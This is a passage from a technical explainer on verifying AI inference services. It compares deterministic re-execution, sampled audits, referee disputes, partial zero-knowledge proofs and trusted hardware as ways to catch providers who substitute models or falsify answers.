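| vLLM, FA3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, Triton | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 242 of 296 | 192 of 384 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, Triton | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 256 of 296 | 3 of 384 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |

The "one pass" columns matter for how long an audit takes. A provider generates a reply one token at a time, but an auditor who already has the reply can process all of it at once, which is much faster. If the two methods round differently, the auditor has to repeat the slower token-by-token process to get an exact match.

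Qin and colleagues' program, Vosti, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Machine-checked proofs cover much of its design. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. It currently runs on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

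Determinism doesn't guarantee correctness. As Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic. An auditor who uses the same faulty software as the provider will therefore get the same wrong answer.

### How many answers to check

An auditor rarely needs to rerun everything. If a fraction p of the answers is false and the auditor checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

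1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of answers are false, checking 300 at random gives a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false answer. The chance is about the same whether the service has produced a hundred thousand answers or a billion. As with sampled proofs, the auditor should choose which answers to check only after the provider has committed to its answers and records.

An auditor needs more checks to catch rarer cheating. If only 0.1% of answers are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the auditor needs about 3,000 to reach 95%. If a provider falsifies a single answer out of a million, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works well against a provider who routinely substitutes a cheaper model, but not against one who changes a single important loan decision.

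Cankaya estimates the computation needed to check 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each for a model with 100 billion active parameters. The basic arithmetic would keep about three server processors busy for a day. Imitating a GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as much work, so the auditor would need 30 or more processors, which is still a small amount of hardware for a large service.

The auditor needs the weights and the prompts, which may be confidential. If the provider can't share them, it can prove the sampled answers instead. At FlashProve's speed in large batches, 300 proofs would take less than 50 minutes of GPU time.

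A customer can also have several providers run the same request. If two disagree, a referee can find the error without repeating the whole computation. Each provider commits to its intermediate results, and the referee compares the results at the halfway point. If they match, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times narrows a million steps down to one, which the referee can check directly. Xia and colleagues note that this works if at least one provider is honest, but a customer can't verify the answer alone.

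### Proving only part of a model

A provider can also reduce costs by proving only the most important part of a model. *DSperse* (Ivanov, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Inference Labs that divides a model into slices and proves each chosen slice separately. The system can use either EZKL or JSTprove.

The customer loses the guarantee that each slice takes the previous slice's output as its input. Suppose one slice doubles a number and the next adds 3, so an input of 5 should give 10 and then 13. A dishonest provider can prove the first slice with the input 5 and the second with the input 20, then report 23 with two valid proofs.

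The customer could catch this by comparing each slice's output with the next slice's input, but those values may reveal something about secret weights. zkComposer avoids this problem with shared commitments, while DSperse leaves the comparison to audits, repeated runs or financial penalties.

A partial proof can be enough if the unproven parts are public. For example, a company might add a few secret layers to the end of an open model. The customer can run the open layers, then check a proof that the secret layers turned that output into the final answer. This works only if both sides round the intermediate values the same way.

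Ivanov and colleagues tested DSperse on LeNet-5, the small image network, divided into five slices. With EZKL, slicing reduced the estimated peak memory for proving, including disk space used as memory, from 32.3 to 20.1 GB. RAM use rose from 4.9 to 7.6 GB, so slicing mainly reduced the need for disk space.

The quantized versions from EZKL and JSTprove chose the same class as the original network for all 70 test images. This is some of the accuracy evidence missing from the JSTprove paper, but only for one very small network.

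*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full proof with random checks. Allen and colleagues explain that in proofs of this kind, the provider commits to the weights and every intermediate value. The verifier picks a random output and follows one path back through the network, checking the calculation at each step. This adds only milliseconds to the provider's work.

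Such checks can detect a different model, because its intermediate values will differ in many places. They protect much less against a provider who invents values. For example, if the provider changes one value in a layer of 5,000, a single random path has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing through it.

### Combining proofs or re-execution with protected hardware

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that uses a trusted execution environment, a type of protected hardware, to settle disputes. Someone who doubts an answer can have the request decrypted and rerun inside this hardware, which then erases the keys. Since the software is deterministic, a different result shows that the original answer was wrong. The prompt stays private as long as the hardware is secure, but nobody checks the answers that go unchallenged.

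Proofs and protected hardware can also work together, although the two methods protect different things in each arrangement:

- A provider can generate proofs inside a protected environment. The hardware then hides the prompt from the provider, and the proof guarantees the answer. If someone breaks the hardware, the prompt is no longer private, but the proof is still sound.
- A provider can attest every answer and prove a random sample. The proofs may expose widespread cheating by a provider who has broken the hardware, but each unproven answer depends on the hardware alone.

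Requiring both an attestation and a proof for the same answer gives customers the strongest protection, because a cheater has to defeat both. Accepting either one as sufficient would be weaker than relying on a single method, because a cheater could attack whichever was easier.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Who must be trusted | What stays private | Cost | Can an outsider check later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
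| Full proof | The developers of the proof tool, and in some cases the participants in its setup | The weights, if the proof is zero-knowledge, but not the prompt from the provider | About 70 to 95 times ordinary prompt processing in FlashProve | Yes, with the proof and the public verification files |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer and anyone with physical access | The prompt, the reply and the weights | Less than 7% in the tests cited above | Yes, but the signature is only as reliable as the hardware |
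| Sampled re-execution | The auditor | Nothing from the auditor | The sampled runs, plus record-keeping or deterministic software | Only with the weights, the prompts and the records |
| Several providers and a referee | The referee and at least one of the providers | Nothing from the other providers | At least one extra run for each request | Only by repeating the run or trusting the referee |
| Partial proof | Whoever runs and connects the unproven parts | The weights in the proven parts | Depends on which parts are proven | Only the proven parts |

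A full proof is the best choice when the weights are secret and there is no auditor or chip manufacturer that everyone trusts. Examples include a smart contract that releases money based on a secret risk model and a lender who may have to defend an individual decision years later. Both can use models small enough for today's tools, and a single wrong answer could be costly.

Attestation suits a hospital that wants to use a hosted language model without showing patient records to the provider. It is also the most practical choice for a busy chatbot when every reply needs some assurance, or for a company that runs its own secret model on rented GPUs.

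Re-running the model is usually best for open models. A customer who suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model can rent a GPU and check a few hundred answers. Re-running also works for a regulator who has access to a company's weights and is looking for widespread cheating.

A partial proof makes sense when a company adds secret layers to an open model, or when a full proof needs too much memory and an auditor can rerun the remaining layers.
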